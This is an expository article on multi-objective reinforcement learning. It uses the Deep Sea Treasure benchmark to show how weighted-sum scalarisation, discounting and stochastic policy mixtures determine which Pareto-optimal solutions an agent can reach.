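# Scalarisation and exploration weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning

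## Reward vectors, Pareto fronts and weights

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The textbook version has a single reward, but many real tasks have several that conflict. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dammed lake whose operators want hydropower, water for farmers and no floods on the shore. Storing more water helps the farmers but raises the risk of a flood. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each goal. A person or program must still choose between the goals eventually, usually by combining the rewards into one score. This step is called scalarisation, and it usually relies on weights.

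### From one reward to several

At each step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy specifies, for every state, which action to take or how likely each action is. Since the consequences of an action may arrive much later, the agent tries to maximise the total of its future rewards, not just the next one. Later rewards usually count less towards this total. A reward that comes k steps later is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps shrinks a reward to about a third. The Q-value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted total of rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by taking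 the highest-valued action in every state. Much of learning consists of improving estimates of these values.

The formal name for this set-up is a Markov decision process, and the multi-objective version changes one part of it. In the notation of Hayes and colleagues, a multi-objective Markov decision process is a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, R⟩. S and A are the states and actions, T holds the probabilities of moving from state to state under each action, γ is the discount factor and μ the distribution of starting states. The new part is R, which returns a list of two or more numbers instead of one. Each number belongs to an objective, and the list is the reward vector. A policy π then has a value vector,

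V^π = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where every r is a reward vector, the sums run separately for each objective, and E averages over chance. Q-values split up in the same way. Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, add a third index to the agent's table, so that Q(s, a, o) holds the expected total for objective o alone.

With a single reward, any two policies can be ranked from a given starting state, because one has a higher total or they tie. If the reward is a vector, one policy can also be ahead on the first objective and behind on the second. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the decision process then doesn't determine which policy is better. The priorities between objectives have to come from outside the process.

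### Deep Sea Treasure

A small test problem called Deep Sea Treasure, which Peter Vamplew and others published in 2011, makes all this concrete. The agent steers a submarine around a grid of ten columns and eleven rows, starting in the top left corner and moving one square up, down, left or right at a time. Each move earns −1 on the time objective. There is one treasure in each column, on the seabed, and the seabed falls away to the right, so the richer treasures are farther off. Reaching a treasure earns its value on the treasure objective and ends the episode. The shortest route takes as many steps as there are columns to cross and rows to descend:

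| Treasure | Columns right | Rows down | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 24 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 50 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 74 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| 124 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

With treasure written first and no discounting, the last row is the value vector (124, −19).

These are the original treasure values. Later versions change them, so two papers that report results on Deep Sea Treasure can be using different problems. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) lists several of these versions, including one that changes the values expressly to give the problem a different shape. In MO-Gymnasium, a standard software library, the best treasure on the default map is worth 23.7, according to the documentation page *Deep-Sea-Treasure*. The library keeps the original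 values in a separate "concave" version, according to its *Available environments* page.

Cassimon and colleagues also think the original is too basic to represent practical problems. The submarine can reach only 60 positions, so a table of about 240 entries covers every state and action, and nothing in the environment is random. This is a fair criticism of a benchmark, but the simplicity is useful for showing what weights do, because every number below can be worked out by hand.

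### Dominance, the front and the hull

One value vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Suppose the submarine takes 15 steps to reach the treasure worth 24, which gives (24, −15). The direct route, (24, −13), dominates this result, and so does (50, −14), which is better on both objectives. Neither (50, −14) nor (16, −9) dominates the other, since the first has more treasure and the second takes less time.

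The Pareto front is the set of attainable value vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. In Deep Sea Treasure it consists of the ten rows of the table, a count that *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) confirms. This holds for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and for undiscounted totals. Discounting can change the front. At γ = 0.9, a treasure of 24 collected on the thirteenth step is worth 6.78, while the 16 collected on the ninth step is worth 6.89. The nearer treasure is then better on both objectives, so the 24 is no longer on the front.

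The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains all the attainable value vectors. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With two objectives, the hull's boundary is like a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the value vectors. Only the upper right edge matters, because higher is better on both axes. In Deep Sea Treasure that edge is a single straight line from (1, −1) to (124, −19). Its midpoint is (62.5, −10), which is more treasure in less time than (50, −14). The 14-step treasure would have to be worth about 90, not 50, to touch the line. The other seven treasures between the ends also fall short, so only the two extreme solutions lie on the edge of the hull, as Dornheim (2022) notes in *gTLO*. A front that sags inwards like this is called non-convex, or concave in many papers.

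Roijers and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that writers on multi-objective problems often use "convex hull" more narrowly than geometers do, to mean only the points on the outer edge that are best for some set of weights.

### Hypervolume

The most common measure of the set of trade-offs an agent finds is hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more objectives) between the solutions and a poor point that every sensible solution beats. Van Moffaert and colleagues use zero treasure in 25 steps as the poor point. The solution (124, −19) then covers a rectangle 124 high and 6 wide, an area of 744. Adding (1, −1) contributes a strip 1 high and 18 wide, which brings the total to 762. All ten solutions together cover 1,155. When Van Moffaert and colleagues trained an agent with a weighted sum, its average hypervolume was 762, the same as the two end points alone.

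The main attraction of hypervolume is that it always increases when a new solution on the front is found, provided that the solution beats the poor point. The size of the increase depends heavily on where the poor point lies. With Van Moffaert and colleagues' choice, the two end points of the front account for 66% of the full area. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, put the poor point at 50 steps, which raises the end points' share to 91%. They also discount at 0.9, which raises it to about 97%. A method can therefore score close to the maximum while missing nearly every compromise on the front, so it is not surprising that the methods they compare on this map finish with similar hypervolumes.

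### What weights are for

A scalarisation is any function f(V, w) that turns a value vector V into a single number, and w, the weight vector, holds one number per objective. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1. The simplest scalarisation is the weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ and so on. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the farthest treasure scores 52.5 and the nearest scores 0. With 0.1 on treasure and 0.9 on time, the farthest scores −4.7 and the nearest −0.8, so the order flips. (No choice of weights makes the weighted sum prefer any of the eight treasures in between.)

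A weight in a weighted sum is the contribution of one unit of an objective, so it has no meaning until the units are fixed, and it is not a percentage of importance. For example, if all the treasure values are divided by 124, so that the best is worth 1, and the weights stay at 0.5 each, the farthest treasure scores −9 and the nearest about −0.5. Equal weights favoured treasure before the rescaling and favour speed after it, even though the user's preferences have not changed.

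Papers use weight vectors for three different purposes, often without separating them. One is to state what a user wants. This works best when the weights have a meaning outside the algorithm. In a mining example from Roijers and colleagues, each objective is the number of kilos of some mineral and the weights are current market prices, scaled to add up to 1, so the weighted sum is proportional to what the minerals would sell for. Most preferences don't come with prices. Hayes and colleagues describe how engineers instead assign some rewards and penalties, train the agent, look at its behaviour and adjust the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer has to guess both what other people want and how the numbers will change the policy. The effect on the policy is hard to guess even in Deep Sea Treasure, where raising the weight on treasure from 0.12 to 0.13 moves the best choice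 from the nearest treasure to the farthest, but raising it from 0.13 to 1 does not change it.

Varying the weights can also produce a range of policies for someone to choose from later. Shah and Jeewa vary the weights in steps of 0.1 and train a separate policy for each combination, which makes 11 policies for two objectives. A combination such as (0.3, 0.7) is useful if it produces a trade-off that the others miss, even if it matches nobody's preference. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of objectives. A full grid with the same spacing has 66 combinations for three objectives and 286 for four.

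Weights also steer exploration. An agent has to act long before its Q-values are accurate, and its actions determine what it learns about. In the algorithm of Van Moffaert and colleagues, the agent scalarises the Q-values of every available action at each step. It takes the action with the best score 90% of the time and a random action otherwise. An action that scores badly under the current weights gets few further trials, so a mistaken early estimate can persist for a long time. The weights therefore affect what the agent learns as well as what it prefers. Some designs keep a separate set of weights for exploration, called an exploration profile, to judge whether a newly tried action is worth remembering.

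A single weight vector can do all three jobs, and in the simplest algorithms it does. But weights that accurately describe a person's preferences may still guide exploration poorly, and finding a useful policy with an exploratory weight vector doesn't show what anyone prefers.

### One policy or many

If the weights are known before training and do not change, the agent needs to learn only one policy. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which one policy is not enough. In the first, the weights become known only after planning. For example, a city wants its public transport to cause little delay and little pollution, and it pays for the pollution with credits whose price changes daily. Replanning the whole network every morning may be infeasible, so the planners compute in advance a set of policies that includes the best one for any price, then choose from it each day. In the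 second situation, the weights are never specified. A new railway line would shorten journeys but spoil a beautiful view, and the committee in charge cannot put a number on the view, or its members disagree about the number. They can still choose from a set of finished plans.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is a reasonable objection to treating multi-objective problems as a separate class. It holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. If so, multi-objective problems are ordinary problems whose reward has not been fully specified. Roijers and colleagues partly concede the point, since the loss of a scenic view, for example, could be priced by the fall in value of the houses that lose it. But they argue that setting weights in advance forces people to judge hypothetical trade-offs, which is much harder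 than choosing between real alternatives. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, had already argued for systems that produce a set of solutions.

This seems broadly right, and Hayes and colleagues give a practical example. Engineers trained a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage both quickly and smoothly, using a single reward that covered both aims, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several scalarisations with various settings and found some policies better than the original ones. This is only one application, and some of the gain may simply have come from a more extensive search. Still, the first group could not tell from its single policy that better ones were available.

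Separate objectives also make an agent's choices easier to question. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If it used one combined score, it could report only that swerving would have lowered that score by 3.451 points. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner could then dispute the estimate or decide that saving the vase justified the extra risk to the dog.

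The set of solutions on a Pareto front can be large. Deep Sea Treasure has ten, but Van Moffaert and colleagues counted 470 for a three-objective version of Mountain Car, another standard test problem. There are two ways to learn such a set. An inner-loop method learns many policies together in one run. An outer-loop method runs a single-policy algorithm repeatedly with different weights. This is easier to build, but it can return only policies that its scalarisation can select, however many weights it tries.

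## The weighted sum and the solutions it can reach

Most reinforcement learning methods that scalarise use the weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation, because it is simple, according to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for multi-objective agents. With n objectives the formula is

f(V, w) = w · V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ.

Linearity makes this score easy to use, but it also explains why eight of the ten solutions on the front of Deep Sea Treasure cannot be reached with any weights.

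### Why ordinary algorithms still work

Roijers and colleagues show in one line what happens when weights multiply a value vector:

w · V^π = w · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] = E[(w · r₁) + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + …].

The second step is valid because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages, and because discounting multiplies every component of a reward vector by the same number. Weighting each reward as it arrives therefore gives the same result as weighting the totals at the end. For example, the direct route to the treasure worth 2 takes three steps. With both weights at 0.5 and no discounting, the steps score −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, a total of −0.5. The route's value vector, (2, −3), has a weighted sum of −0.5 as well.

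The right-hand side of the equation is the value of π in an ordinary decision process whose reward is the single number w · r. Any algorithm for single-objective problems can solve that process without modification. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as one of two attractions of the weighted sum, because the programmer only has to combine the rewards beforehand. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, make the same point about problems that measure average cost per step instead of a discounted total. Roijers and colleagues note that one deterministic policy is enough to reach the highest score, as in the single-objective case.

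The equation needs all the objectives to share one discount factor and one set of transition probabilities. Most multi-objective problems meet both conditions. An exception is when engineers have two rival models of how a machine responds to its controls and want a policy with a good average result across the two. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this problem is NP-hard even with equal weights on the two models, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general. The weighted sum is as simple as before, but it no longer turns the problem into an ordinary decision process.

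Even where the conversion works, keeping the objectives separate during learning may help. Roijers and colleagues suggest that in large problems, where the agent has to approximate its values instead of storing them in a table, each objective's value may be easier to estimate than the combined value.

### A line pushed outwards

The weighted sum also has a geometric interpretation. If we plot the value vectors of Deep Sea Treasure with treasure on the horizontal axis and time on the vertical axis, better results lie further right and higher up. All points with the same score c lie on the line w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ = c, which has slope −w₁/w₂. A higher c gives a parallel line further out. Maximising the weighted sum therefore means moving the line outwards, keeping its slope fixed, to the last point where it touches the attainable set, which is the solution.

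The weights set the slope of the line. With 0.1 on treasure and 0.9 on time, the line falls one unit for every nine it moves to the right, so it leaves the set near the top, where the fast routes are. With 0.9 on treasure and 0.1 on time, it is steep and leaves the set at the far right, where the large treasures are. With three objectives the line becomes a plane, and with more than three it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent in higher dimensions.

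A hyperplane in this final position, touching the set with nothing beyond it, is called a supporting hyperplane. A Pareto-optimal solution (one on the Pareto front) is therefore called "supported" if it maximises the weighted sum for at least one weight vector. In Deep Sea Treasure, only the two extreme solutions are supported. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses the same geometry to explain why training a language model on several rewards with fixed weights can miss good compromises.

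### Positive weights and zero weights

Any policy that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal. Suppose π is such a policy and another policy dominates it. The other policy is then at least as high as π on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. Because every weight is positive, its weighted sum is also higher, which contradicts the assumption that π has the highest.

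This proof assumes nothing about the shape of the front, and it works for any class of policies. The result is classical, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes it from a 1999 book by Miettinen. If the learning algorithm finds the maximum of a weighted sum with positive weights, the solution can never be improved on one objective without making another worse.

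A zero weight removes the guarantee that the winning policy is Pareto-optimal. With all the weight on treasure, none on time, and no discounting, the direct route to the farthest treasure scores 124, and so does an indirect route that takes 25 steps. The vector (124, −19) dominates (124, −25), but a learning algorithm may settle on either because their weighted sums are equal. Grand-Clément proves that the winner is still weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy beats it on every objective at once. The indirect route meets this condition because no other route collects more treasure.

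Giving time a weight of 0.001 is enough to make the direct route score higher, and so is breaking ties by comparing the neglected objective. Discounting can also favour the direct route. At γ = 0.9, the farthest treasure has a discounted value of 18.61 after 19 steps but only 9.89 after 25, so the shorter route scores higher even when time has no weight. The problem is still worth checking for, because evenly spaced grids contain many zeros. With steps of 0.1, a grid for three objectives has 66 weight combinations, 30 of which include at least one zero. For four objectives, 202 of the 286 combinations do.

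### Solutions that no weights select

Positive weights lead only to Pareto-optimal solutions, but there may be many such solutions that no weights lead to. Roijers and colleagues give an example where this matters, in which a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a third site with smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the third because it would partly satisfy two groups of clients.

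Suppose the first place yields 10 tonnes of one mineral, the second 10 tonnes of the other, and the third 4 tonnes of each. Because the weights add up to 1, the third place always scores 4. One of the two weights must be at least 0.5, so one of the specialised places always scores at least 5. No weights therefore give the third place the highest score, although neither of the others dominates it.

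The general proof follows the same pattern. Let P be a point inside the convex hull, and let A and B be two attainable value vectors such that some point M on the line segment between them beats P on every objective. Because the score is linear, the score of M is a weighted average of the scores of A and B, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. P scores less than M and therefore less than at least one of A and B. (With more than two objectives, it may take more than two vectors to build M, but the argument is the same.) In Deep Sea Treasure, the treasure worth 50 is such a point P, since the midpoint between the nearest and farthest treasures beats it on both objectives. One of those two treasures must therefore outscore it, even if no policy achieves the midpoint.

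Engineers knew about this limit long before it became a topic in reinforcement learning. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, call it well known that varying the weights yields points from every part of the front only if the front is convex, and they give a geometrical argument for why. Vamplew and colleagues first stated the limit for reinforcement learning in their 2008 paper, which also presented three test problems with known fronts so that others could measure what an algorithm misses. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, still cite that paper for the point, but restrict it to deterministic policies, which the weighted sum cannot find in the concave regions of a front; agents that may choose at random between policies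 have more options.

If the attainable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal solution maximises the weighted sum for some weights. Grand-Clément's proof starts from a point P on the front. The vectors that are better than P on every objective fill a quadrant above and to the right of it, and none of them is attainable. Both the quadrant and the attainable set are convex, and they do not overlap, so a straight line through P can separate them. The angle of this line gives the weights for P.

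The weights obtained in this way may include a zero. For example, suppose the front is smooth and the second objective equals 1 − x² when the first equals x, for x between 0 and 1. The front is flat at its left end, (0, 1), so any positive weight on the first objective moves the optimum to the right. The point (0, 1) is Pareto-optimal, but it is selected only when the first objective has zero weight. Grand-Clément shows that strictly positive weights are always enough if the attainable set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners, because a line resting on a corner can tilt slightly without losing contact.

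### The switching weight in Deep Sea Treasure

With weight w on treasure and 1 − w on time, a treasure worth T that takes n steps scores wT − (1 − w)n. The nearest treasure scores 2w − 1 and the farthest scores 143w − 19. These are equal at w = 18/141, or about 0.128. Below this weight the nearest treasure scores higher, and above it the farthest does.

At the switching weight, w = 0.128, the nearest and farthest treasures both score −0.74, and the best of the other eight, the treasure worth 2, scores −2.36. The eight also score lower than one of these two at every other weight, because each treasure's score is a straight line in w, and a line that is above another at two points is above it everywhere in between. The nearest treasure scores higher than all eight at w = 0, where only time counts, and at 0.128, so it does throughout that range. By the same reasoning, the farthest treasure scores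 higher than the eight from 0.128 to 1.

Roijers and colleagues use this kind of graph, with the weight on the horizontal axis and one line per policy, to define what a multi-objective algorithm should return if the user's score is a weighted sum. The algorithm needs to keep only enough policies to include a best one for every weight. They call this a convex coverage set, and for Deep Sea Treasure two policies are enough to form one.

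Experiments usually discount rewards, which changes the numbers. At γ = 0.9, the nearest treasure still has the vector (1, −1), because the agent collects it on the first step. The farthest treasure's value shrinks to 124 × 0.9¹⁸ = 18.61, and the time penalty for its 19 steps falls from 19 to 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9¹⁸ = 8.65. These are the two solutions that Shah and Jeewa report for their linear agents, apart from a rounding difference of 0.01. Compared with the nearest treasure, the farthest yields 17.61 more treasure and adds 7.65 to the time penalty, so the switch comes at w = 7.65/(17.61 + 7.65), or about 0.303. The other eight treasures are still suboptimal at every weight.

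This figure explains how the results grouped in the 2013 experiment of Van Moffaert and colleagues, who trained agents with 11 evenly spaced weight vectors and γ = 0.9. Four of the weights on treasure (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) are below 0.303 and seven are above it. The linear agents split into groups of four and seven, with identical results within each group. Without discounting, the same weights would have split two to nine. The linear agents found the best solution to the problem that their weights defined, so more training would not have produced a third treasure.

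A lower discount factor can even change which solutions are supported:

| Discount factor | Vector of the farthest treasure | Best choice as the weight on treasure rises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (124, −19) | 1 up to 0.128, then 124 |
| 0.99 | (103.48, −17.38) | 1 up to 0.138, then 124 |
| 0.9 | (18.61, −8.65) | 1 up to 0.303, then 124 |
| 0.8 | (2.23, −4.93) | 1 up to 0.664, 16 up to 0.875, then 50 |

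At γ = 0.8, the richest treasure, worth 124, is so far away that its discounted value falls below that of the 50, which is also quicker to reach, so the 124 drops off the front. A fairly wide range of weights now selects the 16, which no weights could select before. Shah and Jeewa tried 0.8 while tuning their Chebyshev agents, which use a non-linear score, but abandoned it because the agents performed poorly and missed the optimal solutions. This may be partly because the solutions they were looking for were no longer optimal at γ = 0.8.

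People often choose a discount factor for technical reasons. Grand-Clément notes that most algorithms for discounted problems need more computation as γ approaches 1, which is a good reason to lower γ. But lowering it also changes what a given weight vector means, which people usually don't intend.

### Weights as exchange rates

Weights can be misleading as measures of importance, although Shah and Jeewa describe the usual practice as giving higher weights to the objectives that matter more. In Deep Sea Treasure, a user who considers time four times as important as treasure might choose weights of 0.8 for time and 0.2 for treasure. Without discounting, the nearest treasure then scores −0.6 and the farthest 9.6, so the submarine makes the longest trip on the map.

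The weights are better understood as exchange rates. Weights of 0.2 on treasure and 0.8 on time mean that saving one step is worth four units of treasure. Going from the nearest treasure to the farthest takes 18 more steps and brings in 123 more units, or 6.8 units per step. A user who would give up only four units to save a step therefore does better by making the trip. At the switching weight of 0.128, the user's rate equals 6.8 units per step. According to the manual for MATLAB's *Optimization Toolbox*, weighting coefficients need not correspond directly to the relative importance of the objectives.

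Exchange rates depend on units, so dividing the treasure values by 124 raises the switching weight from 0.128 to 0.948. A common response is to rescale every objective so that its worst value on the front becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. The nearest treasure then has the vector (0, 1), the farthest has (1, 0), and the switch comes at a weight of exactly 0.5. Weights are then easier to interpret because each refers to the whole range of an objective rather than to one arbitrary unit. But someone must know the ranges before training, and the ranges depend on which solutions the map contains.

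Rescaling also cannot recover any of the eight missing treasures. Stretching or shifting an axis keeps straight lines straight, so a point inside the hull stays inside. After rescaling, the treasure worth 50 has the vector (0.40, 0.28) and scores 0.34 at equal weights, while the two ends each score 0.5. Discounting could recover the treasure worth 16 only because it shrinks each treasure by a different factor, depending on how far away it is.

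A weighted sum also keeps the exchange rate between objectives constant, so the tenth step saved is worth exactly as much as the first, however much treasure the agent already has. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) gives a case where this is reasonable, in which every objective is a resource traded on an open market. A company that can sell all its copper at today's price and buy zinc with the proceeds has no reason to want a balanced mixture from its own mines. It loses nothing if the weighted sum misses some compromises, because one of the supported solutions is always worth at least as much.

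Many preferences don't trade one objective for another at a fixed rate. Luo and Pappas mention equipment that wears more with each additional message it sends, so no single rate between messages and wear can describe the trade-off. Ding and colleagues point to systems that serve several users, where designers who care about fairness use non-linear scores. In these cases, no choice of weights would make the weighted sum represent the preference correctly.

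### Even weights, uneven solutions

A supported solution can still be hard to find. If the treasure 14 steps away were worth 100 instead of 50, it would be on the outer edge of the hull and, without discounting, would win for weights on treasure between 0.116 and 0.172. A grid search over weights in steps of 0.1 would miss it, because neither 0.1 nor 0.2 is in that range. If the treasure were worth just under 90, it would lie on the line between the two ends, tie with both at a weight of 0.128, and lose at every other weight.

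On a smooth convex front every solution is supported, but evenly spaced weights still produce unevenly spaced solutions. Das and Dennis trace this to the slope of the front. Each weight vector selects the point where the front is parallel to the lines of equal weighted sum, so the same change in the weights moves the solution further where the front bends gently than where it bends sharply.

The curve 1 − x² from earlier makes this concrete. Its slope at x is −2x, so a weight of w on the first objective selects x = w/(2(1 − w)), or the right-hand end of the curve once this formula exceeds 1. Eleven evenly spaced weights give the following values of x:

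| Weight on the first objective | Selected x |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 1 |

The first few weights produce solutions that a user might barely tell apart. The gaps between solutions then widen to a quarter of the range, and the last four weights all produce the same point. Getting solutions at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 requires weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67. These weights are easy to calculate from a known curve, but a person training an agent usually doesn't know the curve and varies the weights to find it.

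## When a non-convex front is a real obstacle

In a finite, discounted problem where the agent may choose actions at random and the user cares only about average results, the Pareto front has no non-convex parts, and every point on it maximises some weighted sum. A non-convex front is a real obstacle to weighted sums if policies must be deterministic, if each episode matters by itself, if the user's preferences are non-linear, or if the agent's model is too limited to represent every mixture of policies. Papers on multi-objective learning often leave out these conditions and state that weighted sums cannot reach the non-convex parts of a front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes weighted sums as limited to the convex regions.

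### Mixing two treasures

Suppose the submarine in Deep Sea Treasure goes for the farthest treasure with probability p and otherwise takes the nearest. It chooses at random only once, at the starting square, where moving down reaches the nearest treasure and moving right begins the long route. Without discounting, the expected treasure is 124p + (1 − p), or 1 + 123p, and the expected number of steps is 19p + (1 − p), or 1 + 18p. At p ≈ 0.444, the submarine collects about 55.7 units in 9 steps on average, while the best deterministic 9-step policy collects 16.

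Mixing the two ends also beats the other seven compromises:

| Steps | Treasure from a direct route | Chance of the long trip | Average treasure from mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.111 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.222 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.333 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.389 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.444 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 0.667 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 0.722 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | 0.889 | 110.3 |

If the averages of mixtures count as attainable results, these eight treasures are no longer on the Pareto front, which becomes the straight edge of the hull between the two ends. The weighted sum still never selects the treasure worth 50, but a user who cares about averages has no reason to want it.

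The agent doesn't need to toss a coin, because it can follow one policy in one episode and another in the next, as Felten, Talbi and Danoy (2023) note in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition*. Four long trips and five short ones bring in 501 units of treasure in 81 steps, which per trip is exactly the average for p = 4/9.

### Why the attainable set is convex

The same thing happens in any problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1. The proof describes a policy by how much time the agent spends doing what. For each state s and action a, let

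x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^t P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

This is called the occupancy measure. It gives the share of the agent's discounted time that goes to each state-action pair, and the shares add up to 1. The argument has four steps.

1. The value vector depends linearly on these shares. If R(s, a) is the expected reward vector for taking a in s, then V = Σ x(s, a) R(s, a) / (1 − γ).
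2. The shares of every policy satisfy a balance equation for each state. The time spent in a state must equal the time that comes from starting there plus the discounted time that flows in from other states and actions: Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s | s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all s′ and a′.
3. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations belong to some policy. In each state, the policy takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. (If the total is zero, the agent never gets there and any action will do.)
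4. The balance equations are linear, so a weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. By the third step a policy exists for it, and by the first step its value vector is the same weighted average of the two original value vectors.

Every point on the line between two attainable value vectors is therefore attainable, so the set of attainable vectors is convex. This means no Pareto-optimal expected vector lies inside the hull, and the separating-line argument from the previous section gives weights for each one.

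In each state, the action probabilities of the policy built in the third step depend on how much discounted time each original policy spends there, as well as on what each does there. Suppose one policy spends 30% of its discounted time in a state and always turns left there, while another spends 10% of its time there and always turns right. The policy halfway between them turns left in that state 75% of the time, rather than the 50% a simple average would give, because three quarters of the combined visits come from the policy that turns left.

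Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved convexity for stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In their main proof, they show that if a policy is not optimal for any non-zero weights, small changes to its action probabilities in several states can move its value vector in any direction. A policy in a dent in the front would not be optimal for any such weights, but its value vector could not move outwards, so the front has no dents. They also give the occupancy argument and trace its central step to work by Kallenberg in 1983.

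Roijers and colleagues had already listed mixtures of deterministic policies from the hull as sufficient for any score that rises with every objective, provided the user accepts stochastic policies. It therefore seems a little strong for Lu and colleagues to present their result as correcting a belief researchers had held for more than a decade. But an agent that tosses a coin to choose a policy at the start of an episode generally has to remember the result until the end, and Lu and colleagues show that an agent can get the same expected values without remembering anything.

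The two versions of the claim are still easy to confuse. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* credits Lu and colleagues with the convexity result, then states in the next sentence that concave fronts restrict linear methods. For problems of this kind, both statements can be true only if the concave fronts are those of deterministic policies.

### Average outcomes and single outcomes

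No episode of the mixture brings back 55.7 units of treasure in 9 steps. In 44% of episodes the submarine returns with 124 units after 19 steps, and in the other 56% it has 1 unit after a single step. Whether this counts as a compromise depends on when the user applies the score. Let G be the total discounted reward vector of one episode, which varies from episode to episode. There are two standard criteria:

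- The scalarised expected return (SER) is f(E[G], w). It averages the outcomes first and then scores the average.
- The expected scalarised return (ESR) is E[f(G, w)]. It scores each outcome separately and then averages the scores.

For a weighted sum, the score of the average outcome equals the average of the individual scores. In the mixture, four trips in nine are long. With weights of 0.5 each, the long trips score 52.5 and the short ones 0, so the average score is 23.3. The mixture's average outcome also scores 23.3.

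SER and ESR can differ completely when the score is non-linear. Suppose a user needs at least 10 units of treasure within 10 steps, and scores an outcome 1 if it meets both conditions and 0 otherwise. The mixture scores 1 under SER, because its average outcome meets both conditions, but 0 under ESR, because none of its episodes does. The direct route to the treasure worth 16 scores 1 under both criteria.

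Under ESR, tossing a coin between two policies never helps, because the mixture's score is the average of the two policies' scores and can't exceed the higher one. The convexity result therefore doesn't help a user who cares about single episodes, and the treasures in the middle of the map may well be that user's best choices.

SER suits someone who runs a policy many times and cares about the total result. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and wants good average power use, throughput and delay. One slow video hardly matters to the company. ESR suits someone whom the policy affects once, such as a patient choosing a treatment. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* makes the same point about patients, who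 care about their own outcome rather than the overall average.

Suppose a clinic rates recovery and comfort from 0 to 10. An aggressive treatment gives (10, 0), a gentle one (0, 10) and an intermediate one (4, 4). Assigning the first two treatments by coin toss gives an average of (5, 5), which beats the intermediate treatment on both objectives. But each patient still receives either (10, 0) or (0, 10). A patient who finds both of these unacceptable should prefer (4, 4), even though it is worse than the clinic's average. The mining company from the previous section faces a similar choice, but it can alternate between the two specialised sites and average 5 tonnes of each mineral instead of 4. This is a real improvement if its clients can wait a month for their delivery.

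The right criterion can depend on details outside the task. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer is flexible about starting times, so early days make up for late ones and SER is appropriate. If the employer instead fines every late arrival, the commuter needs ESR, even though the roads and trains are the same.

Whether a non-convex front is an obstacle also depends on what counts as an episode. The mixture of long and short trips fails only if each trip matters by itself. If the submarine makes nine trips a day and its owner cares about each day's total, the designer can treat the whole day as one episode. The schedule of four long trips and five short ones then gives a compromise every day, collecting 501 units of treasure in 81 steps, while nine trips to the treasure worth 16 would collect only 144 in the same time.

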